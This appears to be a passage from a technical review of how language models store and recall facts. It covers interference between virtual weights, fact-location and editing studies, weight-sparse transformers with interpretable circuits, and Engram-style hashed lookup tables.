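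Storage can also look diffuse because of the order in which a researcher arranges the inputs. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a transformer that multiplies modulo a prime. Its input vectors look like noise when the numbers are in their usual order. But every nonzero number in this arithmetic is a power of one fixed number, and the vectors form regular waves when the numbers are sorted by exponent. The vectors occupy only about 10 of 112 possible dimensions. Earlier analyses missed this structure because they looked for waves in the usual order.

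Xu's networks were also highly accurate, so spreading a procedure over every matrix does not in itself cause errors. Facts may behave differently, because a network can use one rule to answer every sum but needs some separate space for each birthday.

### Interference in a small language model

Interference is easiest to see in a language model small enough for researchers to measure individual connections. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters that they had trained on English text and code at the AI company Anthropic. The model represents each of the 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary with only 256 numbers, so the vectors for different tokens have to overlap.

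The simplest route through this model runs straight from the current token to the prediction. Let $e_i$ be the vector for the current token $i$, and let $u_j$ be the vector that the model uses to score token $j$ as the next one. The direct contribution of $i$ to the score of $j$ is

$$w_{ij}=e_i\cdot u_j$$

This is called a virtual weight because the model never stores it as a separate number. The model has about 16.8 million such links between tokens, but they all come from the same 2.1 million numbers, so training cannot set each link independently. Turner and colleagues calculated similar weights for the routes through attention and the feed-forward layer, after translating the feed-forward layer into 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. Altogether, the model's 2.9 million parameters expanded into 331 million virtual weights.

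This model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", even though the largest direct link from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The full direct route, which also includes a contribution from the token's position, gives its highest score to "Mrs". Attention gives its highest score to "ely", and the feed-forward layer gives its highest to "ATION". All three also score "E" fairly highly, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds the scores together, and the mistaken link to "utions" doesn't cause an error in the text.

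Turner and colleagues used two measures to find out how common such links are. *Effectiveness* estimates how much a virtual weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a direct link it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{ij}^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is 1 if the current token is $i$ and 0 otherwise, $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large amount of text. A large weight therefore has almost no effect if the other routes keep $p_j$ close to zero whenever token $i$ appears.

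*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove the weight. Loss measures prediction error in units called nats, and a rise of 0.01 nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 1 per cent less probability than before. If token $j$ is never the right answer after token $i$, removing the link changes the loss by

$$\log\!\left(1-p_j\,(1-e^{-w_{ij}})\right)$$

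each time token $i$ appears. For a positive weight this is always an improvement, but it can be a tiny one. If the weight is 3 and $p_j$ is one in a million, the loss falls by about a millionth of a nat.

The link from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, but about a thousand times less effective than the most effective links from "IN". Ranking the links by effectiveness instead of size moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place, behind "T". The rest of the model followed a similar pattern. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from 3.38, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, but the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

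Much of the interference is therefore outweighed before it reaches the output, but that doesn't make it harmless. The pruning test can't measure the harm, because it removed weights that did little rather than weights that did harm. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, about 48 per cent were helpful on average, 13 per cent had no effect and roughly 40 per cent were harmful, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total help in the sample was about 13 times the total harm. Scaling the sample up to the whole model would put the harm at roughly half a nat per token, compared with the 4.9 nats by which the model beats uniform guessing. This is a crude estimate, because the effects of removing single weights don't simply add up and measurement noise inflates both totals. Nobody could delete only the harmful links from the original model, since each is a product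 of numbers that helpful links also use.

The average loss over all tokens also reveals little about rare facts. A model could forget every birthday it had learned and its loss would barely change, because birthdays make up a tiny share of ordinary text. The experiment demonstrates interference in predicting the ends of words, not in recalling facts. The Anthropic researchers had earlier found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger commercial model, that went unused across millions of tokens, but they had not measured whether those weights did harm.

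### Looking for the place where a fact is stored

Other researchers have looked for localised encoding by searching for the few components that a fact depends on. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks in sentences. They focused on its feed-forward neurons, the individual dimensions between the two matrices of a feed-forward layer. They raised each neuron's activity from zero to its normal level and added up the effect on the probability of the correct answer. They then kept the neurons that scored highly for many wordings of the same fact.

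Dai and colleagues identified about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. Switching them off reduced the probability of the correct answer by only 29 per cent on average. The number of neurons is small partly because the researchers adjusted their cut-off until the average lay between two and five. Two facts of the same type, such as two capital cities, shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, while facts of different types shared almost none. Some of the neurons may therefore represent the relation "capital of" more than a particular capital, such as Dublin.

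In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to test which internal vectors affect recall of facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first ran the model normally on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Then they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They kept the noise but restored a single internal vector to its original value. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward layer's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

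This shows where information about the subject passes through the model, which isn't necessarily where the model stores it. To test storage, Meng and colleagues treated a feed-forward matrix $W$ as a linear associative memory and wrote new facts into it. Their editing method, ROME, replaces the matrix with

$$\hat{W}=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$$

where $k$ is the key for the subject, $\Lambda$ is proportional to the difference between the new value and the one that $W$ currently returns, and $C$ describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text. Including $C$ steers the change away from directions that other keys use heavily, which limits interference. The edited model gave the intended answer in 99.8 per cent of 10,000 tests.

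The edit is local to one layer, but it is an outer product, so it can change every entry in that layer's matrix. A successful edit doesn't prove that the layer originally stored the fact. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact equally well. Their results are consistent with a fact depending mainly on a limited range of layers and sharing the weights in those layers with other facts.

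### More specialised storage in stronger models

The degree of sharing also seems to vary between models. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, tested 20 open models on questions about 525 Wikipedia topics, mostly people, places and events. Each feed-forward neuron has a value vector, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to the neuron's activity. For each topic, they found the neurons whose activity differed most between questions about that topic and unrelated questions. They then switched off between 10 and 50 per cent of the value vectors in all but the first five layers, starting with the most topic-specific, and compared how much performance fell on the two sets of questions. A model counts as more specialised if it gets worse at the topic questions but not at the unrelated ones.

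Specialisation had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on the questions. It also increased with model size, from 0.019 in the Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.184 in the one with 14 billion. Part of the correlation may come from how the score works, since a model that can barely answer questions about a topic has little accuracy to lose. Storage is more localised in stronger models, but it is still spread over a large part of the network, since removing a tenth or more of the value vectors is a much larger change than removing four neurons.

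Two of the findings fit the theory of interference. Hong and colleagues found that storage was less specialised for less popular topics in the two models they examined for this, so long-tail facts may be more exposed to interference. When they switched off only the 5 to 10 per cent of vectors most closely tied to one topic, the models answered questions about other topics better than before. Hong and colleagues attributed this to less interference from irrelevant information.

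They then tried to increase specialisation by training Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on web pages about ten popular topics and varying which value vectors the training could change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions started at 60 per cent. It rose to 67 per cent when training changed only the vectors most active for those topics and to 63 per cent when it changed all the vectors, but fell to 58 per cent when it changed a random selection of the same size as the most active set. Qwen2 gave a similar result. These gaps are small for a test of ten topics, and the reported spread in accuracy was as large as 30 points.

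Hong and colleagues also conclude that focused training reduces hallucination, but they used two indirect measures rather than counting false statements. One was semantic entropy, which is high when a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. It fell from 0.67 to 0.50 in Llama 2, but a model that gave the same wrong birthday every time would also score low.

### Conflicting memories and absent ones

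Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, studied confident errors in a setting where they knew exactly what the model had learned. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to associate 1,600 invented identifiers with five-digit codes by training adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. In their account, each memorised fact creates an attractor basin, a region of the space of internal vectors that the model's computation tends to move towards.

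The account distinguishes two kinds of failure. A conflict occurs when the prompt gives one code and the weights hold another, and the two pull the computation in different directions. When a memory is absent, there is no basin, but the output layer still converts the internal vector into digits. Both failures can produce confident answers. In the conflict test, the model got the first digit of the memorised code right about 77 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell to near chance by the fifth digit. Its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over the possible next digits, stayed flat throughout.

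To detect absent memories, Liang and colleagues averaged the model's final internal vectors for each memorised identifier over several wordings, giving a centre $m_i$ for each basin. They then measured the distance from the vector $h(x)$ for a new question to the nearest centre:

$$\delta(x)=\min_i\lVert h(x)-m_i\rVert$$

Questions about memorised identifiers had distances to the nearest centre below 32, while those about unknown ones had distances above 104. A cut-off between these values caught every invented code without rejecting any correct answer. An entropy cut-off strict enough to catch every invented code would have rejected 99.5 per cent of the correct answers, because entropy was close to zero for about 13 per cent of the invented codes. Distance was poor at detecting conflicts, where the nearest centre nearly always belonged to the right identifier.

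Distance also separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly on 196 ordinary questions about capitals, languages and continents, with no adapter. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers built the centres from the 149 of these questions that the model had answered correctly, so those questions were bound to lie near a centre. When the centres came only from questions about capitals, distance did worse than chance at spotting errors about languages.

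When Liang and colleagues trained the feed-forward adapter with a single question wording, distance separated known identifiers from unknown ones well if there were 25 of them, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With 1,600 identifiers, the score fell to 0.43. Training with 53 different wordings raised it to 0.99 with the same number of identifiers and an adapter of the same size, which suggests that the adapter had not run out of room. However, after the varied training, the model stopped using codes given in the prompt. It may have learned to ignore prompts, because none of its training examples required it to read a code from one, or the new memories may have disrupted reading.

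The experiment supports the distinction between conflicting and absent memories, but it doesn't directly test crosstalk between facts in the weights, because its conflicts are between the weights and the prompt. The invented codes provide some indirect evidence. They matched memorised codes far more often than expected by chance, but only about 16 per cent of the matches belonged to the nearest memorised identifier, so confusion with a close neighbour was not the main cause. Liang and colleagues attribute the rest to a bias in the output layer, although crosstalk from many memories at once could also return a distant identifier's code. A learned habit of guessing probably mattered too, because the original model declined to answer questions about unknown identifiers and began inventing codes only after training on questions that all had answers.

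Confident errors may also make up a larger share of all errors as models grow. Liang and colleagues gave trivia questions to 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that larger models made fewer mistakes but were nearly certain of a larger share of them. On one set of questions, the largest model answered 66 per cent wrongly and was nearly certain of 27 per cent of those wrong answers.

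### Facts that large models store but fail to recall

Evidence from much larger models suggests that many errors concern facts still in the weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that precedes it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage, including two that reversed the direction of the fact. For example, a model might correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there.

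GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both leading models at the time, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Rare facts were nearly as likely to be stored as popular ones, but were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-visited. It could recall 63 per cent of the stored rare facts and 85 per cent of the stored popular ones.

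These results count against overwriting as the main cause of errors on such facts, since overwriting would have destroyed the stored copy, but they don't rule out crosstalk. A question that only partly matches a stored key produces a weaker signal against the same noise, so a crowded memory could succeed with the original passage and fail without it. However, a linear associative memory would fail on reversed questions even when nearly empty, because a link from a key to a value doesn't work backwards. When the strongest models reasoned first, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. Better retrieval can therefore prevent many errors without changing how the model stores facts.

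Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, examined the internal workings of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model during failures of this kind. The model correctly gave mathematics when asked to complete a sentence about Isaac Barrow's expertise, but when asked directly about his professional field, it replied that this was not clear. At each layer, Jiang and colleagues converted the internal vector into a ranking of possible next tokens. At the layer where the correct answer ranked first most often, it did so in 31 per cent of failed attempts, compared with 78 per cent of successful ones. In some failures, the correct answer rose in the ranking in the middle layers, and later layers then suppressed it.

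Feed-forward layers contributed more to these errors than attention did. Since these layers also store many of the facts, the errors could come from interference between facts. But a learned tendency to call something unclear could produce the same pattern, and the experiment can't rule out either explanation.

The evidence linking distributed storage to factual errors in large models is still circumstantial. Turner and colleagues measured harmful overlap in a one-layer model that completes words, while the studies of larger models found recall failures without tracing them to overlap between particular facts. A more direct test would be to train two networks on the same text, force one to keep its knowledge more separate, and count the false statements each produces.

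## Networks trained with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained pairs of transformers and forced most of the weights in one of each pair to zero, which left it far fewer connections over which to spread what it learned. They wanted to make the network easier to understand, so they measured the size of the mechanisms inside it and did not count false statements.

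### How the training works

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to every number, or channel, in the vector that passes through the layers. At each training step, Gao and colleagues update all the weights as usual, then keep only the largest in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A weight at zero still receives updates, so a connection can return if its update is large enough. The network starts dense and usually reaches its final sparsity about halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 then remains nonzero.

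A neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept across hundreds of channels. To make up for the lost connections, the researchers widened the network while holding the number of nonzero weights constant. They trained their models on Python code generated by two versions of GPT-4.

Engineers also use "sparse" for mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parts for each token. Nearly all the weights in those parts are nonzero, so these models are dense in the sense used here.

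### A circuit for closing quotation marks

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A circuit is a set of nodes, such as neurons and channels, joined by edges, which are nonzero weights. The search learns which nodes to keep and freezes the rest at their average value over the training text. It stops at a loss of 0.15 nats, where the circuit typically gives the right token a probability of about 86 per cent.

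One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

A later attention head carries this information to the end of the string. An attention head compares a query at the current position with a key at each earlier position, and copies a value from wherever they match best. In this case the query is nearly constant and the key comes from the first neuron, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark. The value comes from the second neuron. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

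The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the task uses. Other circuits have more connections. The parts that count nested brackets have 283, and components that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217.

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. This is good evidence that sparse training makes simple procedures more localised.

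### Whether the circuits are real

Gao and colleagues' circuits passed two tests of whether a circuit performs the task attributed to it. A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task with everything else frozen, and necessary if freezing only the circuit ruins performance.

The bracket task was a stronger test because the researchers could use the circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. In 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The full model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar capability failed in the same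 way, so sparsity made the fault easier to explain but did not remove it.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with models trained on short stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and some also had smaller circuits on the third. But the search could produce circuits for tasks the model had never learned. Drori searched for a circuit for a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after one about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough to do this with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing correctly between "he" and "she".

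In another test, the model had to identify which of two people a pronoun referred to. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts that named a man and a woman. When both people were the same gender, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Some nodes also played a different role in the circuit than in the full model. Freezing such nodes could still harm the full model's performance, so the necessity test wouldn't always expose the problem.

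Drori froze unused nodes at zero instead of at their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Drori points out that this is a fault in the search, not necessarily in sparse training. Still, circuit size alone is weak evidence that anyone has understood a network.

### Bridges to an existing model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse network to explain a dense one that already existed. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense model, with a bridge before each attention and feed-forward layer. At layer $i$, an encoder $f_i$ translates the dense model's vector $h_i^d$ into the sparse model's vector $h_i^s$, and a decoder $g_i$ translates back. Training reduces the translation error

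$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\!\left(f_i(h_i^d),\,h_i^s\right)+\mathrm{NMSE}\!\left(g_i(h_i^s),\,h_i^d\right)$$

where NMSE is the mean squared error divided by a measure of the target's size. Two models could have matching vectors and still use them differently. Training therefore also runs hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and it penalises predictions that differ from the dense model's.

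The researchers then gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they worked out how the channel for the type of mark would change if the mark were single, and passed that change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect. Researchers can therefore use the bridge to find a direction in the dense model that controls a chosen behaviour. This doesn't show that the dense model reaches its answer by the same steps, and both models had only four layers.

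### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. This is partly because computations with scattered nonzero weights usually can't run on the circuits that chips use to multiply regular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, those circuits can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the others can do only about 60 trillion. The training method also calculates updates for all the weights, including those at zero, and leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

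Sparsity also reduces capability. In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, lists this as a continuing problem. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a leading model, but hope it will produce readable models about as capable as GPT-3.

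*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that when training text is limited, sparse models can match dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. But the study used the level of sparsity that made best use of computation, which may be far from the level that makes circuits readable.

Other methods may provide some of the same clarity for less:

- Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, left the weights dense but let only 8 of 8,192 neurons respond in each feed-forward layer. A language model used descriptions of individual neurons to predict when they would respond, and was right 87 per cent of the time. It managed 61 per cent for a dense model with the same loss, where guessing would give 50.
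- Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced a weight matrix in a finished model with the product of two sparse matrices. They did this for single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and for all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small.
- Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, gave ordinary models extra training that concentrated one chosen behaviour in fewer connections. The resulting circuits were on average 8 times smaller than those found by the best existing method.

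### Explaining individual weights

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description could cover everything a weight does across the training distribution. They set one feed-forward weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate conditions as short Python functions, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

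Two checks score each condition $f$. Let $L_0$ be the loss of the intact model and $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. Let $L_f$ be the loss when the weight is active only where $f$ holds, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss when it is active only where $f$ fails. Then

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{L_\varnothing-L_f}{L_\varnothing-L_0},\qquad \text{inverse}=\frac{L_\varnothing-L_{\neg f}}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

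A good description has a recovery near 1, because the weight matters where the condition holds, and an inverse near 0, because the weight doesn't matter elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. A condition that always held would pass both checks, so they also required the condition to hold for no more than half of the tokens.

They tested Gao and colleagues' sparse model, two models from Drori's work with the same architecture (one sparse and one dense), and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed the test on one new portion of text, and the share that passed reliably across ten.

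| Model | One new portion | Reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two Drori models give the fairest comparison, and sparse training made weights about six times as likely to pass the stricter test. An earlier abstract for this study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models, which matches the easier test, but the later abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent, which matches neither column. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the conditions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

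Most nonzero weights in the sparse models therefore have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters can be explained, but this counts the zeros, which make up about 98 or 99 per cent of the total. Some failures may come from the limits of short Python conditions. For example, one weight that makes the model less likely to close a string too early scored −0.98 when conditions could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when they could also refer to the eight tokens before it. Even a successful description specifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and the researchers didn't test whether the descriptions hold for unfamiliar kinds of text.

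### Whether sparse networks make fewer errors

None of these experiments on weight-sparse transformers measured factual accuracy. The models were trained on Python code or children's stories, so they had few facts to recall. Gao and colleagues compared losses on individual tokens and found that sparse and dense models largely had high losses on the same tokens. The correlation between their losses was about as strong as that between two dense models trained from different random starting points. This gives no sign that sparsity removes a particular class of mistake, though Python code would contain few rare facts for a sparse model to lose.

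Theory is also inconclusive. Fewer shared connections should reduce interference, but fewer nonzero weights also leave less capacity for facts. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the positions of the nonzero weights could in principle encode about 11 bits per nonzero weight, well above the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in dense models. These experiments don't show how much of that capacity training can use.

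The evidence on calibration is limited. Gao and colleagues found that their extracted circuits were often poorly calibrated, so they adjusted the circuits' outputs to compensate. They didn't report calibration for the full sparse models.

On robustness, the bracket experiments show only that a sparse model can be fooled. Work on much smaller networks is more encouraging. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes a network that had enough dimensions to keep every feature separate and withstood all 1,000 attempts to fool it with small changes to the input. However, in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), toy networks trained to resist such attacks had less superposition but also discarded more features, so a network that gained robustness this way might lose rare facts.

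The nearest test on large language models is *UNICOMP*, in which von Rad, Cao and Geiger removed half the weights from dense models after training. One pruned version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters kept 84 per cent of its score on knowledge tests but only 40 per cent on reasoning tests. They conclude that factual knowledge largely survives, which looks too generous because the knowledge tests are multiple-choice and guessing raises the scores. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, accuracy fell from 61 to 41 per cent. Since guessing would give 25 per cent, the model lost more than half of its advantage over chance. Removing weights after training also destroys information the network has already stored, whereas a network that is sparse during training can learn to store its knowledge in the weights it has.

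Finding faults is the better-supported benefit. In Senthil Kumar's experiments, the condensed circuits predicted the original model's errors better than ordinary circuits of the same size in 10 of the 11 cases that allowed a comparison. But someone has to choose a behaviour and supply examples of it before searching for a circuit, and Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time to interpret each circuit they studied closely. That is practical for a known bug such as the bracket error, but much less so for diffuse errors, which can appear in almost any answer.

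## Lookup tables inside the model, tested in pretraining

Unlike weight-sparse networks, lookup tables take little enough compute to use in large models, because each token needs only a few of a table's rows. Researchers have therefore been able to measure directly how the tables affect factual recall.

### Finding a few rows among millions

Early designs gave each row a key and a value. The model computed a query from its current vector and read the values whose keys matched the query best. With a million rows, this would take a million comparisons for every token. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) cut the number to a few thousand by building each key from two halves.

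Two lists of 1,000 half-keys give a million combinations, one for each row. The model splits its query in half too, and a row's score is the sum of the scores of its two half-keys. *Large Product Key Memory for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) explains that the model searches each list separately, then searches the combinations of the best half-keys from each. To find the best 32 rows, it would pick the best 32 half-keys from each list and compare the 1,024 rows that combine them. This always finds the best 32 rows, because if a row's first half-key were not among the best 32 in its list, 32 other rows with the same second half-key would score higher.

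A 12-layer transformer with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer transformer and ran twice as fast. Five years later, in *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oguz and colleagues (2024) at Meta replaced the feed-forward part of one or more layers with a memory about 100 times larger than earlier ones, and accuracy on factual questions more than doubled. Extra parameters of any kind let a model store more facts, so their comparison with mixture-of-experts models that had the same number of parameters and used the same computation is more informative. The memory models still did better, especially on factual tasks.

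### How Engram works

Engram, which researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University published in January 2026, chooses its rows directly from the text, without a search. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that names and stock phrases make up much of ordinary text, and that a transformer wastes several layers working out what they mean. They cite an earlier study in which a model processed "Diana, Princess of Wales" and the researchers translated its vector at "Wales" into words after each layer. The vector stood for the country in the first two layers, a royal title by the fourth, and Diana only in the sixth.

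Engram handles the phrase "Princess of Wales" in five steps. For simplicity, suppose each word is one token and the model has just read "Wales".

1. A fixed list merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, accents or a leading space, so "Wales" and "wales" become the same token. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23 per cent.
2. Engram takes the last two tokens, "of wales", and the last three, "princess of wales".
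3. Eight hash functions, called heads, convert each sequence into row numbers. A hash function is fixed arithmetic that scatters its inputs, so even similar phrases get unrelated numbers. Each head has its own table for each length of sequence. Engram reads 16 rows in total and joins them end to end into one vector, $e$.
4. Two trained matrices turn $e$ into a key, $W_K e$, and a value, $W_V e$. Engram compares the key with the hidden state $h$, which is the model's current vector at "Wales", to decide how much of the value to use.
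5. Engram adds the chosen amount of the value to the hidden state, and the rest of the layer carries on from there.

The comparison in the fourth step produces a gate, a number between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard length, $d$ is the number of entries in $h$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The amount added is $\alpha\,W_V e$, plus a small correction that mixes in the amounts from a few earlier positions. The gate is sensitive to slight agreement or disagreement between the hidden state and the key. It is 0.5 when the two are perpendicular. With $d=2{,}560$, and ignoring the trained scale factors in RMSNorm, a cosine of 0.04 raises it to about 0.88 and a cosine of −0.06 lowers it to about 0.05. When Cheng and colleagues plotted the gate over sample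 sentences, it opened at the end of "Princess of Wales", "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way".

The rows for "princess of wales" hold the same numbers whether the text is about Diana or Catherine, so the model still needs attention to bring in which one is meant from earlier in the text. In "the north of Wales", Engram would read the same eight rows for "of wales" but eight different rows for "north of wales".

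Fixed row numbers have a practical advantage over product keys because the computer can work out which rows it needs from the text alone. It can then fetch them from cheap ordinary memory while the graphics processor is still working on earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory, which slowed the model by at most 2.8 per cent.

### Phrases that share rows

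About 99,000 merged tokens can form nearly 10 billion pairs and close to a quadrillion triples. Each head in the main Engram experiments has at most a few million rows, so many phrases have to share each row, which is called a hash collision. "Princess of Wales" might share one of its rows with a fragment of computer code and another with part of a Chinese idiom. Two given phrases will almost never collide in all eight heads, so the combination of rows still identifies the phrase. But training on one phrase changes the numbers in the rows it shares with other phrases.

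Engram's storage is therefore only partly localised. Anyone can calculate exactly which rows a phrase uses, and these are a tiny part of the table. But erasing them would also damage what is stored for every other phrase that uses them. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ serve all phrases, so they are shared as completely as any weights in an ordinary model.

Engram also stores information by phrase rather than by fact. Text that mentions the "Princess of Wales" uses one set of rows in the table, while text that calls her "Diana Spencer" uses different ones. *User as Engram* (2026), which stores facts about individual users in a small Engram model, reports that the model misses a fact entirely when the question uses a different phrase from the one the fact was stored under. Storing each fact under several phrases solved much of the problem, and the model then beat document search on reworded questions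 by 22 percentage points.

Collisions matter most to people who want to edit the table. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes a method that leaves the original table unchanged and stores each edit in a separate vector, indexed by the exact phrase, so that one edit can't disturb another through a shared row. *TF-Engram* (2026) argues that collisions also harm ordinary use, because unrelated phrases that share a row lose their distinct signals.

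Lin (2026), in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, tested that argument on a small model with about 314 million parameters, including the table. One version gave private rows to the 100,000 most frequent pairs and the 100,000 most frequent triples, and the other hashed everything as usual. Both had the same number of parameters. After training on about 82 million tokens, the average loss on new text was 4.480 with the private rows and 4.481 without them. Runs of the same design differed by about ten times that amount.

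Lin suggests that collisions may even be useful, because a shared row can't fit any one phrase too closely. The result makes it unlikely that collisions between common phrases do much harm in a small model. It gives little evidence about rare names, because Lin left those in shared rows, and a model could get many rare facts wrong without much effect on its average loss.

The choice of hash function can also make collisions worse than they need to be. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, studied a related table at the Chinese company Meituan. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the table has $R$ rows, their hash sends a pair with token numbers $a$ and $b$ to row

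$$(aV+b) \bmod R$$

They found that collisions rose sharply when $R$ was close to a multiple of $V$. If $R$ is exactly $30V$, for example, the row depends only on $b$ and the remainder when $a$ is divided by 30, so all the pairs that end in "the" share just 30 rows. With a table size that isn't close to a multiple of $V$, those pairs would spread over far more of the table. Engram uses a different kind of hash, so it doesn't have this problem.

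### How much of a model should be a table

The parameters in a lookup table could instead go into more experts, the parts that a mixture-of-experts model chooses between. To find the best division, Cheng and colleagues fixed both the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. The remaining, inactive parameters add capacity without adding computation. The team then moved some of these from experts to an Engram table, in models of 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion parameters.

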